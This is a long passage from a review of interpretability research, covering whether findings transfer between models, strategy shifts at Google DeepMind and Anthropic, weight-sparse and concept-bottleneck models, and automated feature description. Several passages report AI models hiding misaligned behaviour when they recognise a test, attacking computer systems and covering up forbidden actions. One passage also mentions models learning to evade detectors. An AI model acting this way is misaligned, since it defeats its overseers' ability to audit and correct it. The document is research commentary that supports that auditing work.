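Several causes of the decline in drug research have no close counterpart in interpretability. Researchers don't need a regulator's approval to experiment on a network, and they don't have to wait years for clinical trials. Patents don't influence what they work on either, although secrecy does, because only the companies that own the leading models can examine those models' weights.

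Interpretability researchers also have far better data than biologists, since they can observe and alter every part of a network. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes neural networks as closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and argues that these systems should be much easier to understand than living things.

However, all of this was also true of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, and standard neuroscience methods still failed to explain it, so perfect data cannot make up for a missing theory or a weak test.

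Potts's description also fits a single step of a model's computation better than it fits everything a modern model does. A chatbot that reasons before answering usually picks each token partly at random, and an AI agent reacts to web pages and programs outside the network. According to a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, this means that if researchers change one sentence of a model's reasoning and let the model continue, everything afterwards may differ, whether or not the change mattered.

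One remedy is to have the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer. The experiment then gives a statistical estimate instead of an exact result. If the model is right about half the time, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so researchers will miss sentences with small effects.

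Switching off part of a network can mislead researchers too, because other parts can take over its job and make it look less important than it is. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to full understanding.

Two causes of the drug industry's decline do have counterparts in interpretability. One is poor tests. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced activations using few active entries. This score was easy to compute and improve, like the number of compounds a laboratory screens in a month, but the team later admitted that it didn't know what a better score meant for anything it wanted to do.

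The other is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with cheap generics, and a new interpretability method has to compete with simple tools, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team advises researchers to try simple tools first and develop something complicated only if those fail. This advice makes sense for practical problems, but it leaves less reason to look for deep explanations, even if they are no harder to find than before. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the team's approach, argues that the surviving methods will be those that beat the simple tools, whether or not they produce any understanding.

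Easy discoveries may run out more slowly than in the older fields, because interpretability researchers get a new subject every few months. The Google DeepMind team says it is much easier to make an important contribution on models that reason at length than on SAEs, because fewer people have studied those models. But each new kind of model may also make earlier findings obsolete.

### What carries over from one model to the next

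The damage depends on how many findings survive each change of model. In the invented field described at the beginning, ten researchers explain 40 percentage points of the leading model's behaviour each year and start again from zero every January. Suppose instead that a share τ (tau) of what they have explained still holds for the new model. If they keep working at the same pace, the explained share at the end of each year approaches

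points explained per model / (1 − τ),

up to a maximum of 100%. If half carries over, the explained share is 40% at the end of the first year, 60% at the end of the second and 70% at the end of the third, and it approaches 80%.

Frequent releases then do less harm than they seemed to, because the explained share depends much more on how much models change in a year than on how many releases there are. Suppose a new model arrives every three months, but half of the findings still survive a year of changes. About 84% then survive each release, and the explained share eventually moves between 53% and 63%. With annual releases it moves between 40% and 80%, so the average is nearly the same.

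Nobody seems to have measured τ, but there is some evidence about what carries over to new models. Tools do so fairly well. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses one mathematical transformation per layer to show which concepts a model represents there. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, and its developers released it with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, another company's model. Anthropic also built natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic is releasing versions for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Researchers have to fit such tools to each new model, but computers do most of that work.

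Updating a tool can also take less work than rebuilding it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs on ordinary text, then trained them a little further on chatbot conversations. The updated SAEs were about as good for detecting harmful requests as SAEs trained from scratch on conversations. But a chatbot differs much less from the text predictor it was made from than a new model does from its predecessor.

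Specific findings are less durable. If developers train a new network from scratch, labels for the old network's neurons no longer apply, because neuron 500 in the new network has nothing to do with neuron 500 in the old one. More general findings can carry over. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues often found the same algorithms in models of different sizes, and Cammarata reports that neurons are about as easy to interpret in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones.

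Google DeepMind's team also describes a comparison of models before and after they were trained to reason. The two versions differed mainly in a few habits, such as backtracking. The earlier versions could already backtrack if researchers made them write "wait", but were poor at judging when to do so. Much of what researchers knew about the earlier versions should therefore still apply to the later ones.

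The arrival of reasoning models nevertheless made many methods less useful, because most of them explain a single token and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. The team considers this problem solvable but badly neglected. It also expects developers to eventually move to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave researchers no written reasoning to read. τ could therefore stay high for years and then drop suddenly when developers change how models work.

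The team is particularly wary of studies of very small models such as GPT-2 Small, because these studies may reveal only the quirks of those models. It concedes that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well.

### Researchers, papers and money

Research effort in interpretability has grown very fast so far. In the introduction to a September 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Wiblin wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. If that means from about ten to about 300, the number doubled roughly every year, while research effort in semiconductors took about ten years to double.

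Better figures are hard to find. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on "pragmatic interpretability", the approach Google DeepMind's team now promotes. The category is loose, since the names listed under it include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers. There seem to be no reliable totals for papers or money. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention only "millions of dollars". A useful total would also have to include computing power, which can be a large part of the cost.

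The third premise is therefore a prediction that recent growth will end. The number of researchers can't keep doubling every year, since 300 would become about 300,000 within a decade. AI systems might supply the extra labour, but understanding could still fall behind if capability grew even faster.

### What researchers have achieved

Bloom and colleagues could calculate research productivity in semiconductors because the number of transistors on a chip is a simple measure of output. Interpretability has no such measure. The table compares an earlier and a later result for each of the four standards of understanding. The circuit results come from *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 SAE.

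| Standard | Earlier result | Later result | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts | 2023: about 1.7% of neurons interpretable | 2026: about 90% of neuron poles have one main job | Different models, tools and definitions |
| Tracing a circuit | 2022: over two dozen attention heads for one simple behaviour | 2025: about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for a similar one | Researchers trained the later model to have simple circuits |
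| Reproducing behaviour | 2024: GPT-4 with an SAE at one layer matches a model with 10% of its training compute | 2025: a substitute for a small model picks the same next token about half the time | Different models and measures |
| Predicting or ruling out behaviour | 2024: proof of at least 95% accuracy for tiny one-layer networks | 2026: a network with 32 parameters more or less fully explained, but not one with 432 | Different tasks and standards of proof |

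These results could support almost any conclusion about productivity. If the number of researchers doubled every year, it rose eightfold between 2023 and 2026. The share of readable neurons rose about 53-fold, so productivity would have increased more than sixfold. Much of that increase could come from a looser definition of a readable neuron. Gao, by contrast, writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. Productivity on those measures has always been zero, so it cannot have fallen.

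Effort is just as hard to define. Google DeepMind's team used to study models' internals to understand them. It now also does work that involves only understanding or only internals, such as reading a model's written reasoning or changing its activations without understanding them. A headcount that includes such work is not comparable with one from 2020. The models have also grown, so a fall in output per researcher could be due to their size rather than a shortage of new ideas.

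### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Interpretability has no productivity figure, so the choices of experienced researchers are useful evidence. Google DeepMind's team began to move away from SAEs after testing them on a practical task, recognising requests for harmful help. The team published the results in March 2025.

Smith and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations using weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on other collections of prompts, some of which used unfamiliar tricks to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful. They expected SAEs to do well on these other collections, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

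Instead, the linear probes were almost perfect even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries fit them but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed.

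The SAEs did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently, so a detector could have told them apart by formatting alone. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such problems about as well. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

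In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete explanation as its main goal, partly because the goal seemed too hard. Progress had been disappointing, the error SAEs leave showed no sign of going away, and long reasoning and outside tools had made models' algorithms more complicated. The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which explains the field's successes, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress.

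The team also thinks that different work has become more useful, partly because models now show worrying behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about. It gives special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five years, which favours research that produces useful results soon.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) in Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it often recognised that they were tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find the pattern that represents "this is a test". When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding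 had been useless here. Nanda still considers SAEs good for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what to look for.

The team says the strongest argument for the change is now the promise of the new approach, not the failure of the old one. It calls complete explanation one bet among several and doesn't rule out success with more time.

### Anthropic's change of strategy

Anthropic made a similar decision a year later, and Lindsey's reasons for it are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore need tools that inspect activations directly. They also need to explain incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Difficulty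 also played a part, since Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

Anthropic's investigations of several cybersecurity incidents show how much is still missing. The company could not identify a single root cause, and its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

Neither change of strategy proves that returns have diminished, because a team should switch projects whenever another would achieve more, even if the old one is as productive as ever. Neither team gives figures showing that recent work on complete explanation achieved less than earlier work. When they call the goal too hard, they are judging how far away it is, which is little evidence that progress towards it has slowed. The two decisions also aren't independent, because Lindsey commented on a draft of Google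 DeepMind's post and led the work behind the post's main example.

The changes do affect the third premise. Two of the best-equipped teams now put less effort into complete explanation, so effort towards it may be shrinking even as the field grows.

### The dispute over the track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". They list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that seem to influence a network's answer. Researchers replaced a network's layers with random values and found that some of these maps barely changed, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Another team found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used different text.

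These failures are real, but Hendrycks and Hiscott barely weigh them against successes. Saliency maps are also a weak example because they don't identify a network's internal parts.

Potts answered criticism of this kind in August 2025 with a list of successes. In 2013, two researchers used a method for studying an image recogniser to find a better design, which set a new standard. Discovering induction heads led to improvements in an alternative type of language model. Studying how models track word order helped developers build models that can handle very long texts. But these advances all made models more capable, so they don't show that understanding is catching up with capability.

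Potts conceded that the field had no success story in safety yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions and, as far as the public knows, did not need to find a circuit.

More results have come out since then, starting with the tests of Sonnet 4.5. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both using activation probes to look for dangerous requests, with a language model checking suspicious cases. Activation probes are a broader class of detector that includes linear probes. Both systems are meant to detect misuse by people, not misaligned models. The probes are useful and take little compute, but in Google DeepMind's tests some known tricks still got past every method more than 1% of the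 time.

A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic used them to trace unprompted replies in Russian to faulty training data. In 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never said it suspected a test, the autoencoders indicated such suspicion more than 5% of the time. Rates just above 5% are weaker evidence, because the autoencoders gave a rate of 4% even in ordinary use. *The Decoder* reports that the autoencoders get general topics right about 64% of the time, but specific quotes and numbers only 24% of the time.

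If probes and similar tools count as interpretability, it is therefore no longer reasonable to say that there are no returns. But Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended high-level methods of this kind, so they can claim some of the credit. Hendrycks called the outcome ["entirely foreseeable"] in a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement. The practical returns are still small if only detailed explanations of mechanisms count.

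Gao defended the ambitious goal four days after that announcement. Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works should help people predict when it will fail on a new kind of model, and that the field has plenty of room to measure progress because it still scores zero on the strictest measures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is similarly hopeful about SAEs in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, even though SAEs had not helped in Garriga-Alonso's own research.

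One commenter replied to Gao that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter added that if researchers settle for less certainty, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter thought that simple detectors can ultimately achieve less than a deeper understanding, which might be harder to evade, because using the detectors gives models an incentive to hide what they are meant to find.

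Gao hopes to explain a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and then use its recurring patterns to explain one like GPT-2. This depends on findings carrying over from one model to the next, which researchers could test by recording how many hours they spend explaining each model.

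## Training networks to be easier to understand

Interpretability researchers usually study networks that developers have already trained to predict text or recognise pictures. Nothing in the usual training procedure favours mechanisms that people can follow, so some of the difficulty may come from how networks are trained rather than how large they are. Cammarata's retrained image recogniser also suggests this, since its last layer became readable after design changes that engineers had introduced for other reasons.

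If mechanistic interpretability does face diminishing returns as models scale, developers could train networks to be easier to understand. OpenAI tried this by removing most of a network's connections. The company Guide Labs routed a language model's predictions through named concepts. OpenAI's method requires far more computing power but makes the computation easier to trace, whereas Guide Labs' method mainly makes the last step readable.

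### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary (dense) language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

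To measure how easy a network is to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could reach a fixed level of performance while every other part stayed frozen at its average activation. This set is the circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect its parts. Performance has to be fixed because otherwise a circuit could be made smaller by letting it do the task worse.

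By this measure, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered which kind it was, and an attention head carried that information to the end of the quoted text.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model set the number of closing brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Predicting the failure meets part of the strongest standard of understanding, though only for one simple skill. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had picked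 those tasks because they looked easy.

### Size and cost

Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model eases this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues widened a model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. Each neuron had fewer connections because the wider model had more neurons but the same total number of connections.

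That is the reverse of the size effect, but it has held only for small models. The researchers struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Qwen3-8B has at least a hundred times as many nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described keeping circuits simple at larger sizes as a challenge in November 2026.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability.

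Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply large blocks of numbers, and a few scattered weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues see room for better software but expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, which makes it infeasible to train a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency "a terrible cost" and considers having to train new models a drawback, but one worth accepting because the resulting circuits are so clean.

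### Do smaller circuits mean better understanding?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits, but the search for circuits proved unreliable. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten parts.

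In another test, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which is the wrong rule. The full model wasn't using that rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Many of the circuits were wrong almost every time on those same-gender sentences.

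Drori blames the search and leaves open whether sparse training itself works. Drori's version set the unused parts to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. Still, circuit size is an easy score to improve, and it is doubtful that smaller circuits predict better understanding.

Counting weights can also mislead. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed up to 90% of the weights from trained image recognisers. The circuits then contained about nine times fewer weights, but slightly more parts. They looked simpler only because the whole network had fewer weights. OpenAI's 16-fold figure also counts weights, so some of it may have the same cause. That can't explain all of it, since Drori counted parts and still found smaller circuits in most cases. Zhang's networks had also learned their tasks before losing any weights, whereas OpenAI's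 had to learn with few weights.

The best independent evidence for sparse training comes from studying individual weights rather than searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, had an AI system write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text and accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect, and if restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25% of the effect.

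About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a short rule that passed reliably. The share was 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same design and training text. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, but even in OpenAI's model, most of the nonzero weights had no such rule.

### A layer of named concepts

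Guide Labs' method adds a readable step just before the output and leaves the connections unchanged. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They work for Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells such models and offers Steerling-8B through its Clarity product.

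The researchers first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice, and trained an AI system to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then inserted a concept module between the model's last layer and its output. The module splits the final list of activations into three parts, so that the score of every possible next token is

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

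The known concepts come from the library. There are about three times as many unknown concepts, which are patterns the model learns on its own during training. The residual is what remains. If the token "goalkeeper" has a score of 10, for example, the known concept "football" might contribute 6 points, unknown concepts 3 and the residual 1. The contributions add up exactly to the score because the output step only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results.

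Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power, with and without the module. Some wrote one token at a time, as most chatbots do, and others filled in hidden tokens in any order, as Steerling-8B does. They measured four properties of the module and fitted each with a curve of the form

metric = limit ± *A* × *C*^(−β),

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A*, β and the limit come from the data. All four metrics improved with computing power in both kinds of model. A second set of curves treated model size and the amount of data separately. More parameters mainly helped the module detect concepts and keep known and unknown ones apart, while more data mainly helped the concepts match their names.

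The researchers then used the smaller models to predict Steerling-8B's results.

| Metric | What it measures | Better | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Overlap between known and unknown concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
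| Concept contribution | Share of the score that comes from concepts of either kind | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | An AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match its name | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the predictions were close. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the fourth, independence loss, as better than predicted. It was better than the simpler curve predicted, but about two and a half times as high as predicted by the curve based on size and data, which fitted the small models better. The result also depends on the stage of training. Independence loss was 1.91 after the main training run and 1.55 after a further stage with a revised penalty, but it rose to 2.86 after the model was trained to follow instructions, which is worse than either curve predicted.

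### What the metrics leave out

A low concept loss can be misleading because nearly all the correct labels are "absent". If a passage has 10 of the 33,000 labels, a module that ignored the passage and gave every concept the same small probability could have a loss of about 0.003. Concept contribution includes unknown concepts, which have no human labels, so a contribution of 88% doesn't mean that people can understand 88% of the prediction.

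Guide Labs accepts that the metrics test the specific interface it trained the model to provide. Training directly targeted every metric except the match between concepts and their names, which makes that metric's improvement the most interesting of the four. But good scores did not guarantee that the concepts could be used to steer the model. Madsen and colleagues tried this near the end of the main run by strengthening chosen concepts. The model's contribution and alignment scores were already close to their final values, yet some of the rarer concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. Steering scored 1.02 out of 2 when judged on both fluency and how strongly the concept came through, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Steering reached 1.15 after the researchers trained the model to respond to it.

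The module's position is a more basic limit, because all the computation in the layers before it remains as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole network. If such a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module might show that concepts about Texas and cities raised the score of "Austin", but it would not show how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

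Information can also bypass the named concepts through the residual, which exists for this purpose and carries about 12% of the score on average. Dropping the residual would raise the concept contribution to 100% by definition, but in a small trial this reduced capability so much that the researchers kept it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists unlabelled concepts and residual paths among the remedies for "leakage", in which named concepts carry information not described by their names. A network with another route for that information is less likely to send it through the named concepts. However, under the definition in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), the extra route is itself a form of leakage.

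Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes someone's gender. The contributions would still add up perfectly, but the label would be incomplete. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that can reveal such leakage in image recognisers. It involves shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, making them meaningless, and retraining the models. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but an older one leaked strongly because its output layer could use extra information in the exact strength of each concept.

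Steerling-8B's output layer also uses exact strengths. None of the four metrics is a test of this kind. During the main training run, the researchers limited leakage by replacing the model's own concept activations with the correct labels at least half the time. They phased this out in the next stage because correct labels aren't available when people use the model.

### What would make a developer accept the cost

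The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up less than 1% of a leading model's if the concept library stayed the same size. But Guide Labs hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts, which would make the module larger. Using the same library at every model size also complicates the company's finding that the loss in performance does not grow with scale. In a model with 10 million parameters, the module accounts for about 89% of the total, so the smallest models were badly handicapped and any larger model would look better by comparison.

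Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, ahead of two of the six older open models in the comparison and well behind the best, which scored 67.3%. All six had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also differed in data and design, so the comparison can't show how much the module reduces capability.

A leading developer would probably want to know what it would gain from training a model this way. It can already use prompts and linear probes on ordinary models, and in Guide Labs' first test a prompt worked better than the built-in controls. A convincing trial would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have the module, hide the same bad behaviour in both, and see whether auditors find it more often in the model with the module. Developers might also adopt the module if customers or regulators insisted on traceable outputs, even if it revealed nothing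 new.

Weight-sparse training is too expensive for commercial models, but it could still be useful for research. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same circuit patterns in larger dense models. They also propose training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception. In an early trial, they linked a small sparse model to a dense one, changed the sparse model's internal representation of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text, and made the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the text with the other mark.

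Developers will most readily adopt changes that pay for themselves. For example, they let attention heads share components to save money, and this seems to have made circuits more compact.

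## How automated interpretability works and how well it does

Developers could also leave networks as they are and have AI systems interpret them. In automated interpretability, one AI system (the explainer model) studies another (the subject model). In the simplest version, the explainer writes a short description of each neuron. A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need about 37,000 hours to describe every neuron in Qwen3-8B, and leading models are far larger. An AI system can write a description for a fraction of a cent. But people can't check millions of descriptions either, so the usefulness of automated interpretability depends largely on how well computers can test them.

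### Describing neurons with GPT-4

Many later pipelines follow a design that OpenAI published in 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The process had four steps:

1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and picked out the passages that made a neuron fire most strongly.
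2. GPT-4 read these passages, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, read only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages.
4. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This was the score, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description.

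*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, also describes the team's stricter test. Like the test Tigges and colleagues later used, it puts the predicted activations into the subject model and measures the effect on the model's output. This takes much more computing power, so the team mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

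According to OpenAI's announcement of the project, more than 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The team then searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. In one layer, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons, but the search had adjusted the combinations to raise that score.

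The team also found that scores rose slowly as the explainer model grew, though even GPT-4 described neurons worse than people did. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

This looks like a strong size effect, but a low score can have several causes. A neuron in a larger model may have no short description, the explainer may have missed a good one, or the simulator may have misapplied it. The tools have also improved since 2023. In November 2026, AI agents wrote descriptions that worked well for strong activations in a model with 35 billion parameters.

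### Cheaper tests

High scores can mislead too. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, warns that simulation can reward overly broad descriptions. Suppose a neuron fires for "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", but its description says "the word stop". The simulator will predict a high activation for every "stop". In the passages that activate the neuron most, nearly every "stop" follows "don't", so the correlation is high. But if only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" in ordinary text, nine out of ten of those predictions will be false alarms there.

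In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) described features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had found in two models with eight and nine billion parameters. They developed tests of these descriptions that also use passages in which the feature does not activate. In the detection test, a model uses the description to identify which of 100 passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model uses the description to classify the marks as correct or incorrect. A third test takes even less compute. It uses a small model to turn the texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and checks whether the description is closer to passages that activate the feature than to those that don't.

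To see how good a guide each test was, people rated 81 descriptions.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing matched people's judgement at least as well as simulation did and cost much less, although the cheapest test matched it less well. With only 81 descriptions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 could be due to chance. The raters judged only how well a description fitted the text, whereas a safety researcher cares more about whether it helps predict what the model will do.

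Writing the descriptions cost about $20 per 100,000 features. Even the cheap tests cost far more. Detection, for example, costs roughly 30 times as much as writing the descriptions.

The choice of examples also affects the explanations. An explainer given only the strongest activations wrote specific descriptions that often failed for weaker ones. Using examples from the whole range produced descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too vague. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 15% of the features in one large dictionary never fired, so there were no examples to give the explainer. That share fell to 1% with text more like the training data. A feature for a secret trigger could remain inactive in both samples.

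Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Features with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output, so a pipeline that uses only inputs may wrongly reject them.

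Larger explainers again wrote better descriptions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and both did about as well as a person. The researchers had designed their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's score.

### Agents that run experiments

In a fixed pipeline, the explainer gets one batch of examples and cannot test its guess, but an agent can. MAIA, an early agent for image models, can generate a picture, edit it, run the subject model on it and use the result to plan another experiment. Such an agent could test Cammarata's new explanation of the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars.

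MAIA's developers tested it on artificial neurons whose function they knew. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an older one-step method and slightly preferred them to ones written by people.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar agent for language models, called InterpAgent. It starts with a one-shot description of a feature, written by the language model that runs the agent. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model being studied, and scores the description on seven measures. It revises the description up to four times.

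For one feature, the one-shot description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responds to informal French, which the first description did not mention. For another feature, the agent found two competing descriptions, one about code and equations and one about medical research, and reported the feature as polysemantic.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also report that a revised description was the best one 79% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. Each one-shot description was compared with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would be best 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude therefore did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini did worse. Choosing the best of five descriptions should still help, but a fairer test would compare the agent with the best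 of five separate one-shot descriptions.

The agent can also search for features. In OpenAI's weight-sparse model, it found two of the four neurons for quotation marks that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand. This took less than two minutes instead of about a day. However, the researchers had given it prompts already sorted into 16 categories, including text in single quotes and text in double quotes, so it didn't have to come up with that distinction itself. One of the neurons it missed fires for both kinds of quotation mark and so could not distinguish the two categories.

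### What a description costs

The price of describing a feature depends on which model writes the description and how thoroughly it checks the result. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a more structured language for descriptions, estimates about $0.0002 per description with GPT-4o mini and $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses newer models and reports a cost of $0.0235 per feature, including scoring. Writing the description takes about 4,200 tokens, and scoring it takes more than 26,000.

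The last column of the table applies each price to the roughly 12 million features that fired in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Source | What the price covers | Cost per feature | Cost for 12 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Description only | $0.0002 | $2,400 |
| *Semantic Regexes* | Description only, with GPT-4o | $0.003 | about $40,000 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Description, experiments and revisions, with GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $73,000 |
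| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | Description and scores | $0.0235 | $282,000 |
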